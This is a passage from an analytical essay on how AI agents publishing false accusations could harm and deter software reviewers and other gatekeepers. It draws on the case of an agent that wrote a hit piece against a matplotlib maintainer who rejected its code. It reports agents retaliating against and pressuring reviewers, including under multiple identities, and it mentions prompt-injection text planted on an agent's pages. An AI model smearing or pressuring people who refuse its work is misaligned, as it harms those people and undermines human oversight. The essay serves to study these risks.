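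The target is also poorly placed to correct a false accusation. In two experiments, Ecker and Antonio found that retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect, and that a source's expertise made no difference. Shambaugh knew better than anyone why he had closed the request, but he had an obvious interest in denying the charge. A colleague or a newspaper could probably correct the accusation more effectively than the target could.

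A reply can also spread the accusation. One commenter, nstp, told Shambaugh that he would now be "that guy who shouted at" an AI model. *There was not, they did not* suggests that an accused politician would be better off not commenting, because the public may forget the "not" in a denial and remember the misdeed.

This seems too strong as advice to a smeared reviewer. A bare denial rejects one explanation without supplying another. In the classic experiments on false reports, which Mickelberg and colleagues summarise, people read that carelessly stored flammable materials had caused a warehouse fire. Many kept relying on this explanation after it was retracted, but people who learned of another cause, such as arson, gave it up much more easily. Shambaugh could offer an alternative because he had a mundane, checkable reason for closing the request. A reviewer who had rejected something on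 judgement alone would have less to offer in place of the accusation.

Accusers normally bear some risk too. Thorson's dissertation reports two further experiments in which people thought less of politicians who made false claims, which gives politicians a reason to be careful. An anonymous operator, or an agent that can start again under another name, has no such reason. If each reply took five hours, an operator whose agents published 100 accusations overnight would create 500 hours of work for other people at very little risk.

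### When the reader is a machine

A chatbot with access to search looks up web pages and summarises them, so an employer who asks about a job applicant could read a one-sentence summary of the accusation without seeing the blog post it came from. This harms the applicant only if the chatbot finds the post and repeats the accusation, and a person or a screening program then acts on it.

Shambaugh tried a version of this on himself by asking several chatbots to research his case. He found that their safety filters often ended the conversation at once. He took this as self-regulation by the big AI companies, and worried that models running on people's own computers would have no such filters.

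Two of Shambaugh's readers had a more mundane explanation for the refusals. People had posted a string of characters that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue all over the agent's code pages. If the readers are right, the refusals had nothing to do with whether the accusation was fair, and the string would also have stopped a model checking the accusation for Shambaugh. One of them, Kim Bruning, added that the pages contained many attempts at prompt injection, which is text written to hijack any model that reads it. An accuser could also use prompt injection to steer a chatbot's answers to an employer.

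If Shambaugh is right about how Ars Technica got its invented quotations, AI systems that read a story can also add false statements to it, which may then appear in a more respectable publication than the original accusation did. A reader of his blog noted that Wikipedia accepts Ars Technica as a source.

Neither episode involved a hiring tool acting on a planted accusation, which is probably what job applicants should worry about most. A researcher could test for this fairly easily by inventing applicants with equivalent CVs, publishing an accusation against half of them and a rebuttal for half of the accused, and comparing how the tool scored everyone. A model might do better than the participants in the study by Cohen and colleagues, since it can read the accusation and the reply side by side. Or it might report only that the applicant had been involved in a "controversy". That would be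 an innuendo much like the question about Bob Talbert, even though it sounds fair to both sides, and it could lose someone an interview.

### What an obscure accusation can still do

Most accusations on the internet probably reach almost nobody. Strangers have little reason to look for a post by an unknown author about an unknown person, and even less reason to finish it. The post about Shambaugh became famous largely because a machine had written it, and that novelty will wear off. The experiments don't measure reach, because the researchers showed the accusation to every participant. Their effect sizes measure harm per reader, so an accusation read by five people who will never deal with the target does almost no harm to the target's reputation.

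This is a strong reason to think that the typical smear would do little public damage. But a job applicant can lose a great deal even if only the person making the hiring decision finds the post, and so can a freelancer if a new client sees it or a researcher if someone deciding on their promotion does. The danger is greater for someone with a rare name and little else about them online, since the accusation may be the first search result. Someone with a common name like John Smith is fairly safe, although an accusation against one John Smith could hurt another.

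Cohen and colleagues came closest to measuring this sort of loss. Their participants rated the fictional candidates and also chose between pairs of them, as voters would. Two days after reading the posts, they were still less likely to choose a candidate who had been accused and cleared than one who had never been accused (d = −0.22). The effect is small, and voting differs from hiring. But employers often choose between nearly equal applicants, and a small disadvantage can then decide who gets the job.

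Other harms don't depend on how many people see the accusation. Shambaugh spent hours on his first reply the day the attack appeared, then talked to several reporters and wrote three more posts. Going to court would also have cost him money, and he would have had trouble knowing whom to sue while the operator stayed anonymous.

A post can distress its target even if nobody else reads it. Shambaugh was luckier than most people would be, because he already knew that an AI agent had written the post and so didn't take it for the work of an obsessive who might come and hurt him. Someone who thought a human had written it would have had good reason to be frightened.

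## Whether accusations lose credibility when they become common

The experiments on false accusations tested one accusation at a time, on readers who had no reason to think that machines were producing them in bulk. Readers might respond differently if AI agents published thousands of accusations a week. The accusations might overwhelm their targets, because a smear would take almost no effort to write but just as long to answer as it does now. Alternatively, readers might learn to ignore accusations, much as they learned to ignore spam.

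If readers learn to distrust these accusations, the deterrence argument gets weaker as attacks multiply, since a reviewer has little to fear from a post that nobody believes. But the total harm could still rise if the number of accusations grew faster than their credibility fell, and some readers could learn much faster than others.

### What a sensible reader would conclude

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a reader should discount an accusation. Let g be the share of reviewers who are guilty of misconduct, a the share of guilty reviewers who face an accusation, and b the share of innocent reviewers who face one. The probability that an accused reviewer is guilty is then

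P(guilty, given an accusation) = (g × a) / (g × a + (1 − g) × b)

In this invented example, 2% of reviewers are guilty. At first, 50% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent face an accusation, so the probability that an accused reviewer is guilty is 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0098), or about 51%. Later, accusations become easy to make, and 60% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent face one. The probability falls to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.196), or about 6%. The table shows these figures as counts for 10,000 reviewers.

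| | Accusations costly | Accusations cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty reviewers who face an accusation | 100 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Innocent reviewers who face an accusation | 98 of 9,800 | 1,960 of 9,800 |
| Probability that an accused reviewer is guilty | 51% | 6% |
| Probability that an unaccused reviewer is guilty | 1% | 1% |

The fall from 51% to 6% may not change what readers decide to do, even though it seems to support the prediction that they will learn. Suppose an employer turns down anyone with more than a 5% chance of being guilty. This rule suits an employer who thinks that hiring a guilty person would be 19 times as bad as missing out on an innocent one, which is a reasonable view when dozens of good people have applied and missing out on one matters little. The employer turns down every accused applicant in both columns of the table, so the share of innocent reviewers turned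 down rises from 1% to 20%, even though the employer now correctly believes that nearly all the accused are innocent.

An employer with a 10% limit would turn down every accused reviewer in the first period and none in the second. That spares 1,960 innocent people and 120 guilty ones.

Employers with no fixed limit might still use an accusation to choose between two equally good applicants. Even when accusations are easy to make, an accused reviewer is almost six times as likely to be guilty as an unaccused one, so it makes sense to pick the unaccused one. An accusation is uninformative only when the innocent are as likely to face one as the guilty. An agent that attacked everyone who refused it, fairly or unfairly, would come close to meeting that condition, but an employer would have to know that such an agent had written the post to disregard it on those grounds.

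The example also allows a rough estimate of total harm, if we assume that an innocent person is harmed in proportion to how far the accusation raises a reader's suspicion above the 2% that applies to everybody. When accusations become easy to make, each does about a thirteenth as much harm as when they were hard to make, but twenty times as many innocent people are accused, so total harm rises by about 55%. If still more innocent people were accused, the total would eventually fall, reaching zero when the innocent were accused as often as the guilty. On these assumptions, reviewers are worst off when false accusations are already common but readers still give them some weight.

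### Employers who stopped trusting cover letters

All of this assumes that readers know how common false accusations have become. Some good evidence that people can work out things like this comes from job applications on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire programmers and other workers for short projects.

Before language models were widespread, a carefully tailored job application showed that the applicant had made an effort, and employers valued that. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that an application one standard deviation better tailored improved the applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Once anyone could produce a tailored application in seconds, employers' willingness to pay for one fell sharply.

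*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers more than five million applications on the same site from before and after April 2023, when the site gave some of its users a one-click tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work.

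So readers can learn quickly. But the employers couldn't see who had used AI, and they also discounted letters written without it. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications carried no information, and found that employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The harm in the real market may have been smaller, since Cui and colleagues found no measurable change in overall hiring or in how many jobs workers completed. Still, if readers treated accusations as these employers treated cover letters, honest accusations would lose much of their credibility.

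The employers also began to give more weight to workers' records on the site. The correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22%. A similar shift would help a maintainer whose ten years of public work could outweigh a blog post, but it would not help a newcomer.

These employers were unusually well placed to learn. The average job attracted about 51 bids, so they could see dozens of suspiciously polished letters side by side, and they later found out how well the person they hired did the work. By contrast, someone who looks up a reviewer's name may find a single accusation and never learn whether it was true.

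### Readers who fail to discount

Readers may not know how little effort an accusation took. A thousand-word post with links to somebody's old code looks like it took an angry person an evening to write, and readers can reasonably assume that someone who spent that long on a complaint has grounds for it. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about science. A convincing appearance used to be evidence of good work because the two usually went together, and generative AI breaks that connection. The paper cites an experiment in which reviewers mistook 32% of abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones, so even readers who know that fakes exist can't always identify them.

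Other readers know that agents smear people but see only one smear. An employer who searches for one name does not see the 1,960 innocent people in the example. To discount the accusation properly, the employer would have to consider how many similar posts exist about other people, which would be an unusual thing to do while reading about an applicant.

General distrust of AI may not help much either. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. Warning people in advance about AI-generated information lowered their trust in it generally, but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the misleading AI-written article they then read. The article swayed them whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI. Debunking the article reduced its influence, but only a warning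 and a debunking together eliminated it. If smears work the same way, a public that has learned to distrust AI would still need a correction for each smear, and the target would have to supply it.

Some evidence, however, suggests that people may be reluctant to condemn someone on a machine's word. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether short statements about past experiences were truthful, with help from an AI lie detector. They wrongly rejected the AI's confident accusations. But these participants knew that the accuser was a machine and had the accused person's own words to judge, while readers of a smear may have neither advantage.

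### The cost to true accusations

Readers who learn to ignore accusations will ignore true ones too. In the example, each of the 120 guilty reviewers who are accused can correctly point out that most such accusations are now false.

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) called this kind of advantage the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. They were writing about faked audio and video, and they worried that a person caught on a genuine recording could call it a fake. They noticed that the dividend grows as the public becomes better informed about fakes. Teaching people to doubt what they read about strangers would protect innocent targets, but it would also give guilty ones an excuse.

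*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as one minus the probability that a recording is genuine. By that measure, an accused reviewer's deniability in the example rises from about 50% to 94%, whether or not the reviewer did anything wrong.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether such denials work. Participants read or watched a real report of a politician saying something insensitive or embarrassing. The four politicians, two from each party, were no longer in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a response, written by the researchers, falsely claiming that the story was misinformation. One version of the response played on the difficulty of knowing what is true, and the other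 on hostility towards the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

After a written report, the first version of the misinformation claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a claim of misinformation. Even participants from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable. When participants saw video instead, the claims made no measurable difference in three of four comparisons.

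The results for text are the most relevant to gatekeepers because complaints about a reviewer or an official usually come in writing. A journal referee who had unfairly blocked a rival's paper could claim that an AI agent invented the accusation after a rejection, and some readers would probably believe the referee.

It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from public awareness of fakes. In the remaining experiment, claiming misinformation did better than apologising by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead of 0.06 over a plain denial could easily have been chance. Liars may always have benefited this much from denying the truth, or plain denials may also have become more effective now that everyone has heard of fake news, which Schiff and colleagues could not test. The effect on belief was also modest. In the experiment with the clearest question, 44% of people who saw no response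 believed the politician had really made the remark, compared with 35% to 36% of those who saw a claim of misinformation.

A denial can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which discusses evidence at the International Criminal Court, points out that a claim of fakery can have procedural value without persuading the judges. In an ordinary workplace, a guilty person could demand that the accuser prove who they are and where the evidence came from. A junior researcher complaining about a senior one might well give up at that point. Named accusers would probably keep more credibility than anonymous ones, but people with good reason to fear retaliation often need to stay anonymous.

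The deterrence argument leaves out another effect of the liar's dividend on gatekeepers, some of whom make accusations as part of their job. A journalist may accuse a company of hiding an accident, or a referee may tell an editor that an author made up data. If the public stopped taking any accusation seriously, smears would do gatekeepers less harm, but exposing wrongdoing would also achieve less. Something like this happened on a small scale after the matplotlib attack, when Ars Technica's retraction led some people to conclude that Shambaugh's true story about the agent was false. Counting the gatekeepers who resigned or went quiet would not detect this loss, because the journalist and the referee would still be doing their jobs.

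### Whether fears of AI misinformation are overblown

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes the best-known argument that AI will make little difference to misinformation, which is that demand limits how much of it people consume. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. Most were consumed by a small group of very active users with strong political loyalties or little trust in institutions. Producing more misinformation would not make other people want it or give anyone more time to read it.

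They make a similar argument about the quality of fakes. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would never see the improved fakes. AI can also help reliable outlets. Reliable content is so much more common that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. Long before generative AI, people could also make plausible fakes and claim the liar's dividend by citing such fakes to dismiss real evidence. Whether that excuse works depends more on partisanship and on whether the audience already trusts the person making it.

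This case has held up rather well for elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the large effects many people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. There were incidents, such as the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and went to as many as 20,000 voters in New Hampshire. But according to Calvet-Bademunt, the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed the results of elections it studied, including those in the UK and France.

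*Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) agrees that no catastrophe occurred in 2024, but warns that this "should not be mistaken for stability". The way people find information has also changed since 2023. By August 2026, millions of people were using chatbots to look up information about elections, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). An argument that relies on people's loyalty to mainstream outlets is weaker if a chatbot chooses their sources.

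*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 field experiment that gives some support to each side. The researchers gave 17,199 readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper, one of two picture quizzes. One group had to tell AI-generated photographs from real ones and got 28% of the answers right. The other group had to name the countries where photographs had been taken and got 88% right.

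The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news sources, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, by 0.05. Yet readers who took the quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more over the next three days, and they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions five months later. They trusted the paper slightly less but seem to have found it more useful, presumably because they thought the alternatives were worse. About 94% of the participants already subscribed, so the result may not apply to people who don't trust any newspaper. One of the four researchers also works for the Süddeutsche Zeitung.

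This is encouraging for a target like Shambaugh, whose side of the story several trusted newspapers reported, but most targets will never get a newspaper to write about them.

Simon and colleagues wrote about misinformation in public life, and their argument does not transfer easily to smears of private individuals. They say that a larger supply of misinformation matters only where demand is unmet or supply is limited. False stories about presidents are plentiful, but before AI agents there were hardly any about the maintainers of charting software, because nobody took the trouble to write them. The demand for such stories is small but real, and comes from people who look up a particular name for a particular reason. Most private people also lack the large body of reliable reporting that outweighs false stories about a president.

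Elections are also a poor test because they add up millions of decisions. A false story that changes 200 votes will rarely affect the result, so researchers can correctly report that AI made no difference. But an applicant can lose a job if a false story changes one employer's mind. AI could therefore seriously harm many individuals without swinging an election.

### Using volume to exhaust attention

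Some attackers may not need anyone to believe their accusations. *Lawful but Awful* (2025), a survey of laws against online misinformation, suggests that the quantity of disinformation may be a bigger concern than its quality. A person or an agent could publish so many accusations that nobody has time to check them.

The effect of a flood of accusations depends on whether readers are free to ignore them. Members of the public are, which is why Simon and colleagues expect a flood of misinformation to have little effect on them. But a university's misconduct office or a professional body's disciplinary panel may have to look at every complaint it receives. Software projects already have a similar problem with low-quality bug reports written by AI.

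In the invented example, the number of accusations rises from 198 to 2,080. If each takes ten hours to investigate, finding one guilty reviewer takes about 173 hours instead of 20. An office with time for only 198 investigations would have caught 100 guilty reviewers before the increase, but would now catch about 11 if it chose cases at random. The office could fail at its job even if it knew that most complaints were false.

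Many accusations against the same person raise a different problem, because readers may assume they come from independent sources. In the example where accusations are easy to make, guilty reviewers are three times as likely as innocent ones to be accused, so one accusation raises the probability of guilt from 2% to 6%. Three independent accusations would raise it to about 36%. If a single agent wrote all three under different names, the probability is still about 6%, but a reader who doesn't know that would put it at 36%, six times too high. This is plausible, because the agent that pressured a maintainer during AISI's tests had created several identities to do it.

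A flood of accusations can be more effective if it is well timed. Chesney and Citron describe "decisional chokepoints", short periods in which someone makes a decision that is hard to reverse. Their examples include elections and a sports draft. If accusations arrive the day before a committee votes on a promotion, the target may be able to disprove them all by the following week and still not get the promotion.

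### Who would learn to ignore accusations

Other developers on the same project would probably be the first to learn to discount such posts, which they already have the most reason to doubt. Employers who hire often may also learn quickly, as they did with cover letters. For these readers, the prediction that accusations will lose their force seems about right.

Even when accusations become common, they don't seem to lose credibility with people who look up a name once, such as a new client or a member of a hiring committee. These people see one post and rarely find out whether they judged it correctly, so they have little chance to learn.

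Investigators would probably become sceptical quickly but still struggle with the workload. Most of the public would never see a typical accusation, so their opinion of it would hardly matter.

Chatbots and screening software are harder to predict. A developer could in principle train a model to give anonymous accusations almost no weight, which would benefit all its users at once. But if the developer didn't, or if the model learned to also dismiss true complaints, they would all be misled in the same way.

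## How an attack on one person changes the decisions of others

If the deterrence argument is right, most of the damage would come from the decisions of people whom no agent has attacked. Suppose the maintainer of another library reads about Shambaugh and then receives a dubious pull request from an agent. She might close it, approve it, or quit maintaining software. Her choice depends on what she thinks will happen to her and on what she thinks people in her position are supposed to do. Legal scholars disagree about which matters more.

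### Fear of punishment and fear of standing out

American courts took up the idea of a chilling effect in the 1950s and 1960s. In New York Times v. Sullivan, a 1964 libel case, the Supreme Court worried that critics of officials would hold back even true statements because they might be unable to prove them in court or afford to try. A year later, in a case about a Louisiana law against subversive organisations, Justice Brennan wrote that an appeal might protect the people on trial but not others who kept quiet in the meantime, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chilling Effect*. A smeared reviewer's rebuttal has the same limitation, because even if it eventually convinces everybody, other reviewers will have made many decisions by then.

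*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) turned the courts' worry into a theory. People who know their conduct is lawful still have to consider that a court might wrongly rule against them, and that defending themselves is expensive even if they win. Some will sensibly keep quiet. Schauer treated this as a branch of decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty.

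The theory also applies to reviewers if strangers who search for a reviewer's name take the place of the court. A reviewer may be sure that a refusal was right and still expect some of those strangers to think it was wrong. Reviewers are worse off than speakers in one respect, because a speaker who fears a vague law can read it and avoid anything it might cover. Reviewers have no way to look up which refusals an agent will retaliate against, so their only safe course is to refuse nothing.

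Schauer wrote about punishment by the state, but harassment by private people can have the same effect. Youn (2013) discusses a case in which people who had signed a petition feared harassment if the state released their names.

In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney argues that this theory gets the psychology wrong. He points out that people often don't know the law and often don't weigh pros and cons. He cites a research review that found the deterrent effects of criminal punishment to be "modest to negligible". He thinks people who feel threatened or unsure do what they see others doing.

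Penney relies partly on a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room with a still point of light that seemed to move and asked how far it had moved. People who were alone gave widely varying answers. Groups of three converged on a shared answer, and their members kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's 2025 book, lists four things that make people conform like this: being watched, being uncertain, facing a personal threat, and facing someone with power or authority. People conform more when more of these are present.

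The two theories can have opposite implications for a gatekeeper. Schauer's implies that fear of an attack leads to fewer refusals, while Penney's implies that the effect depends on what the reviewer believes is normal. On Penney's theory, a nervous matplotlib maintainer who wanted to fit in would have refused the agent, because the project had a written policy on AI contributions and other developers supported it. In a project with no policy, a reviewer who had just read thirty comments calling such refusals prejudiced might approve to fit in. Penney adds that people on social media often can't tell what is expected of them, because too many different audiences are watching, and that many cope by saying less. Attacks may therefore do the most harm where nobody has settled the rules yet.

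Penney also predicts that more personal threats have more effect. He describes how someone impersonated the novelist and editor Stephanie Feldman on Twitter, made her appear to support "white genocide", and tried to get her fired. She received daily threats for months and withdrew from social media. She became too frightened to promote a book she had edited, partly because she feared attacks on its contributors. Those writers therefore lost some publicity, although nobody had attacked them.

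This explains well why attacks silence their targets, but it fits poorly with the deterrence argument, which is mainly about onlookers. A maintainer who reads about Shambaugh has not been personally threatened. By Penney's account, the attack on Feldman also chilled her friends and colleagues, who could easily imagine being next. A maintainer of an unrelated library on another continent would presumably be much less affected.

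Some evidence shows that people respond even to threats that aren't aimed at them in particular. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies in 2013, Google searches for terms likely to get someone in trouble with the government fell by about 4% across 41 countries, according to research by Marthews and Tucker that Penney cites. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused Facebook data, 25% of the more than 2,200 American social media users in one survey said they had begun to censor their Facebook posts, and 10% said they had deleted or deactivated their accounts.

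Being spied on differs from being smeared, and people's survey answers may not match their behavior. Still, far more users reported going quiet than leaving. Bedi observes that the legal community treats the chilling effect as self-evident, though researchers have hardly tested it.

### When the role stops being worth it

Even if people are less calculating than Schauer supposed, his approach is useful because it makes the argument's assumptions explicit. Suppose that a person stays in a role as long as

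V > p × L

Here V is what a year in the role is worth to that person, compared with whatever else they would do with the time. The chance of an attack during the year, as they see it, is p, and L is what an attack would cost them. (The letters have new meanings here. In the earlier formula for lost gatekeepers, p was the share of onlookers who change their conduct, and this model is one way to work that share out.)

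In an invented example, 1,000 people hold a role, and the value they get from a year in it is spread evenly between 0 and 100. An attack would do each of them 500 worth of harm on the same scale. If they think the chance of an attack that year is 1%, the expected harm is 5, and the 50 people who value the role at less than that leave. If publicity makes them think the chance is 10%, the expected harm is 50, and 500 people leave.

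This calculation doesn't use the true number of attacks. If the real chance had stayed at 1%, 450 people would have left because of a danger that hadn't grown. People could easily overestimate the danger, because newspapers report the refusal that ended in a hit piece and never the thousands that ended with a closed request. But some readers will conclude that the story made the news because such attacks are rare.

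The result depends heavily on L. Most smears will probably reach almost nobody, and if people expected to lose 50 instead of 500, only 5% would leave even at a 10% chance of attack. A professor with a permanent job also has less to fear from a search result than a graduate student about to apply for jobs, so the first to leave would probably be mostly people at the start of their careers.

Assuming an even spread of values probably also overstates how many people would leave when the risk is small. Maintaining free software is tiring, so most people who barely value the role have already left. If the remaining values run from 40 to 100, nobody leaves until the perceived chance of attack passes 8%. At 10%, a sixth of the maintainers leave, and at 20% they all do. If a study found no departures at a low level of risk, we could then infer very little about what would happen at twice that level.

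### Approving instead of leaving

The same comparison applies to a single refusal, where p is the chance that the refusal brings an attack. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 dubious contributions, and the value to them of refusing each one is spread evenly between 0 and 10. If an attack would mean a loss of 500 and its chance is 0.1%, the expected loss from refusing is 0.5, so the reviewer approves 50 contributions that they would otherwise have refused. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is 5 and they approve half. These chances are a tenth of those in the previous example but change the same share of decisions, because a reviewer values one refusal much less than the whole role.

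A reviewer who can either leave or become more lenient will often choose leniency. Suppose a maintainer values her role at 60 points and expects to turn down five agents this year. Each rejection carries a 2% chance of an attack that would do her 500 points of harm, while each approval of bad code would feel to her like a loss of 3 points. On average, she ends up with 10 points if she rejects all five, 45 if she approves them all, and none if she leaves.

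| What she does | Her reckoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and refuses all five | 60 − 5 × (2% × 500) | 10 |
| Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Stays and approves all five | 60 − 5 × 3 | 45 |

She stays and approves everything. Anyone counting resignations would put her down as undeterred.

The choice changes if somebody is likely to notice the bad code. If she would lose 15 in respect among her colleagues by approving it, and only 10 from expected attacks by refusing, she refuses all five requests. She could also leave the requests open and hope that another maintainer closes them. I suspect this would be the most common response, though it stops working if every maintainer does it.

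### Honest officials under threat

Economists have modelled the same problem in government. Much of their earlier work on lobbying assumed that interest groups influence politicians by giving them things, such as bribes or campaign money. In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) modelled a group that can harass politicians instead. The politicians in their model are honest and want to win re-election. They choose good policies in all circumstances if nobody can threaten them, but only in some if a group can harass them.

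So an honest and able politician may adopt a bad policy without taking a bribe or leaving office. This is leniency on a larger scale, and voters couldn't prevent it by choosing more honest candidates. Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public will want to make politicians harder to harass and holding office more rewarding.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, added bribes and the decision to seek office. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels offered Colombian officials. In the model, "lead" also covers lawsuits and smear campaigns in the media. They quote Adam Smith's 1776 complaint that a member of parliament who opposed the monopolists could expect "the most infamous abuse and detraction".

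The model has two stages. In the first, people decide whether to apply for a public post. Each could earn a private-sector salary equal to their ability, so they apply only if they expect the post to be worth at least that much. The recruiters can see everyone's ability and choose the most able applicant. In the second stage, a pressure group uses bribes and threats to get the new official to hand over some public resource.

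Suppose the post pays 100. With no pressure group, everyone with an ability of up to 100 applies, and the post goes to someone with an ability of 100. If people expect the group to leave them worse off by 15, the post is worth 85 to them, and the best applicant has an ability of 85. The recruiters fill the post and make no mistake, but the public gets a less able official.

Dal Bó and colleagues also found that officials with discretion over more resources would be corrupt more often and less able. This is one reason to think the matplotlib maintainers were poor targets, because they were applying a policy.

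The prediction about ability is less convincing for volunteers than for officials. It assumes that the people who would do the job best could also earn the most elsewhere. But most maintainers already have a paid job and do their volunteer work in the evenings, and the most skilled may well enjoy it the most. Attacks would then drive away the people least attached to the work, who aren't necessarily the most able. The model also assumes that outside groups put pressure on public officials but not on people in private jobs. Its creators defend this as a difference of degree. Agents could narrow that difference, since a company's engineer can refuse an agent's code just as a volunteer can. Someone who quit a public role to escape smears would gain little if the next job were equally exposed.

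For paid officials the prediction is more plausible, though only counts of who actually leaves and who replaces them can test it.

### Why a successful threat may leave no record

In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded that 463 mayors resign and threatened them with kidnapping or murder. Two months later it had killed two of them, and 222, nearly half, had resigned, according to Dal Bó and colleagues. A count of the murders alone would leave out those resignations.

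These mayors faced an armed group with a history of killing people, and each knew that the demand applied to them. MJ Rathbun's post threatened nobody else, and a hostile blog post is far less serious than a murder. But in both cases, if people give in, the attacker has no reason to carry out the threat, so the most effective threats can produce the fewest attacks. *Chilling Effect* (Karst, 1986) describes a similar problem in law, where people who are too afraid to speak are never prosecuted and so never get the chance to challenge the law that frightened them.

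Suppose reviewers refuse 10,000 contributions from agents in a year, and 1% of those refusals lead to an attack, for a total of 100 attacks. The next year, the agents send just as many contributions of the same quality, but the reviewers are nervous about attacks and approve half of what they would have refused. There are now 5,000 refusals and 50 attacks. Someone who counted only the attacks would report that the problem had halved, when attacks had fallen only because reviewers were refusing less. Counting attacks per refusal wouldn't reveal this either, since the rate is still 1%. A researcher would have to check whether reviewers became more lenient towards contributions of similar quality after a well-known attack.

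The deterrence argument is hard to refute by counting attacks, which is partly a weakness. Its supporters can read an increase as a sign that agents are becoming more dangerous, and a decrease as a sign that reviewers have given in. But attacks would also decrease if developers had made agents behave better, so a low number supports neither side without evidence on how reviewers decide.

A threat still needs some attacks to make it believable. A human extortionist has to build a fearsome reputation and then profits from it. Rathbun gained nothing from its attack on Shambaugh, since matplotlib never merged the code, but reviewers who have heard about the attack may be more afraid when another agent complains about a refusal. Agents could therefore become more frightening as a group without any of them planning it.

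People may also hold back from a role for fear of smears that nobody has published. Dal Bó and colleagues mention Michael Portillo, a British politician who had spoken about homosexual experiences in his youth. In 2001 he hesitated to run for the Conservative Party leadership because he feared an anti-gay smear campaign, but he eventually ran.

### Why people stay

The simple model leaves out several reasons why people might stay. Some people become more determined when somebody tries to pressure them. A reviewer's routine refusal can become a matter of principle after an agent calls the reviewer a coward. In the model, this defiance adds to V, the value of the role.

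Defiance probably does more to prevent resignations than leniency. Resigning after an attack looks like surrender, and people hate to surrender in public. But a reviewer can approve a doubtful contribution the following month without appearing to give in, and so without feeling beaten.

Colleagues can also reduce the loss. They can answer the accusation more credibly than the target can, and they can reassure onlookers, who learn from the episode how their own colleagues would treat them. Citron and Penney (2019), in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, report that women and marginalised groups withdraw from the internet in response to harassment, but describe this retreat as "not inevitable". If Penney is right about conformity, seeing twenty maintainers defend a refusal would also make refusing seem more normal to other reviewers.

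Habituation could also lower the loss, either because readers stop believing such posts or because reviewers and maintainers who have seen colleagues get through many smears stop caring about them. But habituation comes with more frequent attacks, which raise p, so the expected loss could rise or fall. Repeated attacks on one person may also wear them down. Feldman received daily threats for months, and Penney writes that the attack still affects her life.

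Finally, a person can come out of an attack with a better reputation. Shambaugh told his story to the international press, and many programmers who had never heard of him now know that he stood by his project's policy. Dal Bó and Di Tella suggest that a sensible public might ignore damaging reports about a politician's private life and prefer "strong" leaders, because harassment works less well on them. If the public treated reviewers the same way, people could come to respect a reviewer more for having been smeared.

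The table uses the same 1,000 people, who each think they have a 10% chance of an attack that would cost them 500, and changes one thing at a time. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| What changes | Expected cost of an attack | Share who leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50% |
| Defiance adds 20 to the value of the role | 50 | 30% |
| Colleagues' support halves the loss | 25 | 25% |
| Attacks become three times as likely but cost only 100 | 30 | 30% |
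| Surviving an attack brings a gain in standing worth 200 | 30 | 30% |

Each of these helps, but none keeps everybody in the role. Support requires colleagues, and many small software projects have only one maintainer. The gain in standing is likely to shrink as the novelty wears off. Relying on people who don't mind being attacked is also risky, because they may ignore fair criticism as easily as they ignore a smear.

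### An attacker that holds no grudge and never tires

An AI agent should be less frightening than a human attacker in at least one way, because it won't turn up at the target's house. The agent Rathbun also didn't continue its quarrel online. If an attack by a human would do the target 500 units of harm, mostly through fear of what comes next, a similar attack by an attacker known to be an AI agent might do 200. The agent's attack would then have to be two and a half times as likely to have the same deterrent effect.

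Penney argues that punishment deters people when it is intense, swift and seemingly certain. He thought these conditions were rare but might become more common as AI made it possible to target individuals, though he had law enforcement in mind. Rathbun was swift, publishing its attack within hours, but its retaliation was far from certain, because it attacked Shambaugh and, by his account, nobody else. Reviewers have good reason to expect that any particular refusal will pass without incident unless agents start to retaliate much more consistently. Agents could easily do so, because their attacks cost almost nothing.

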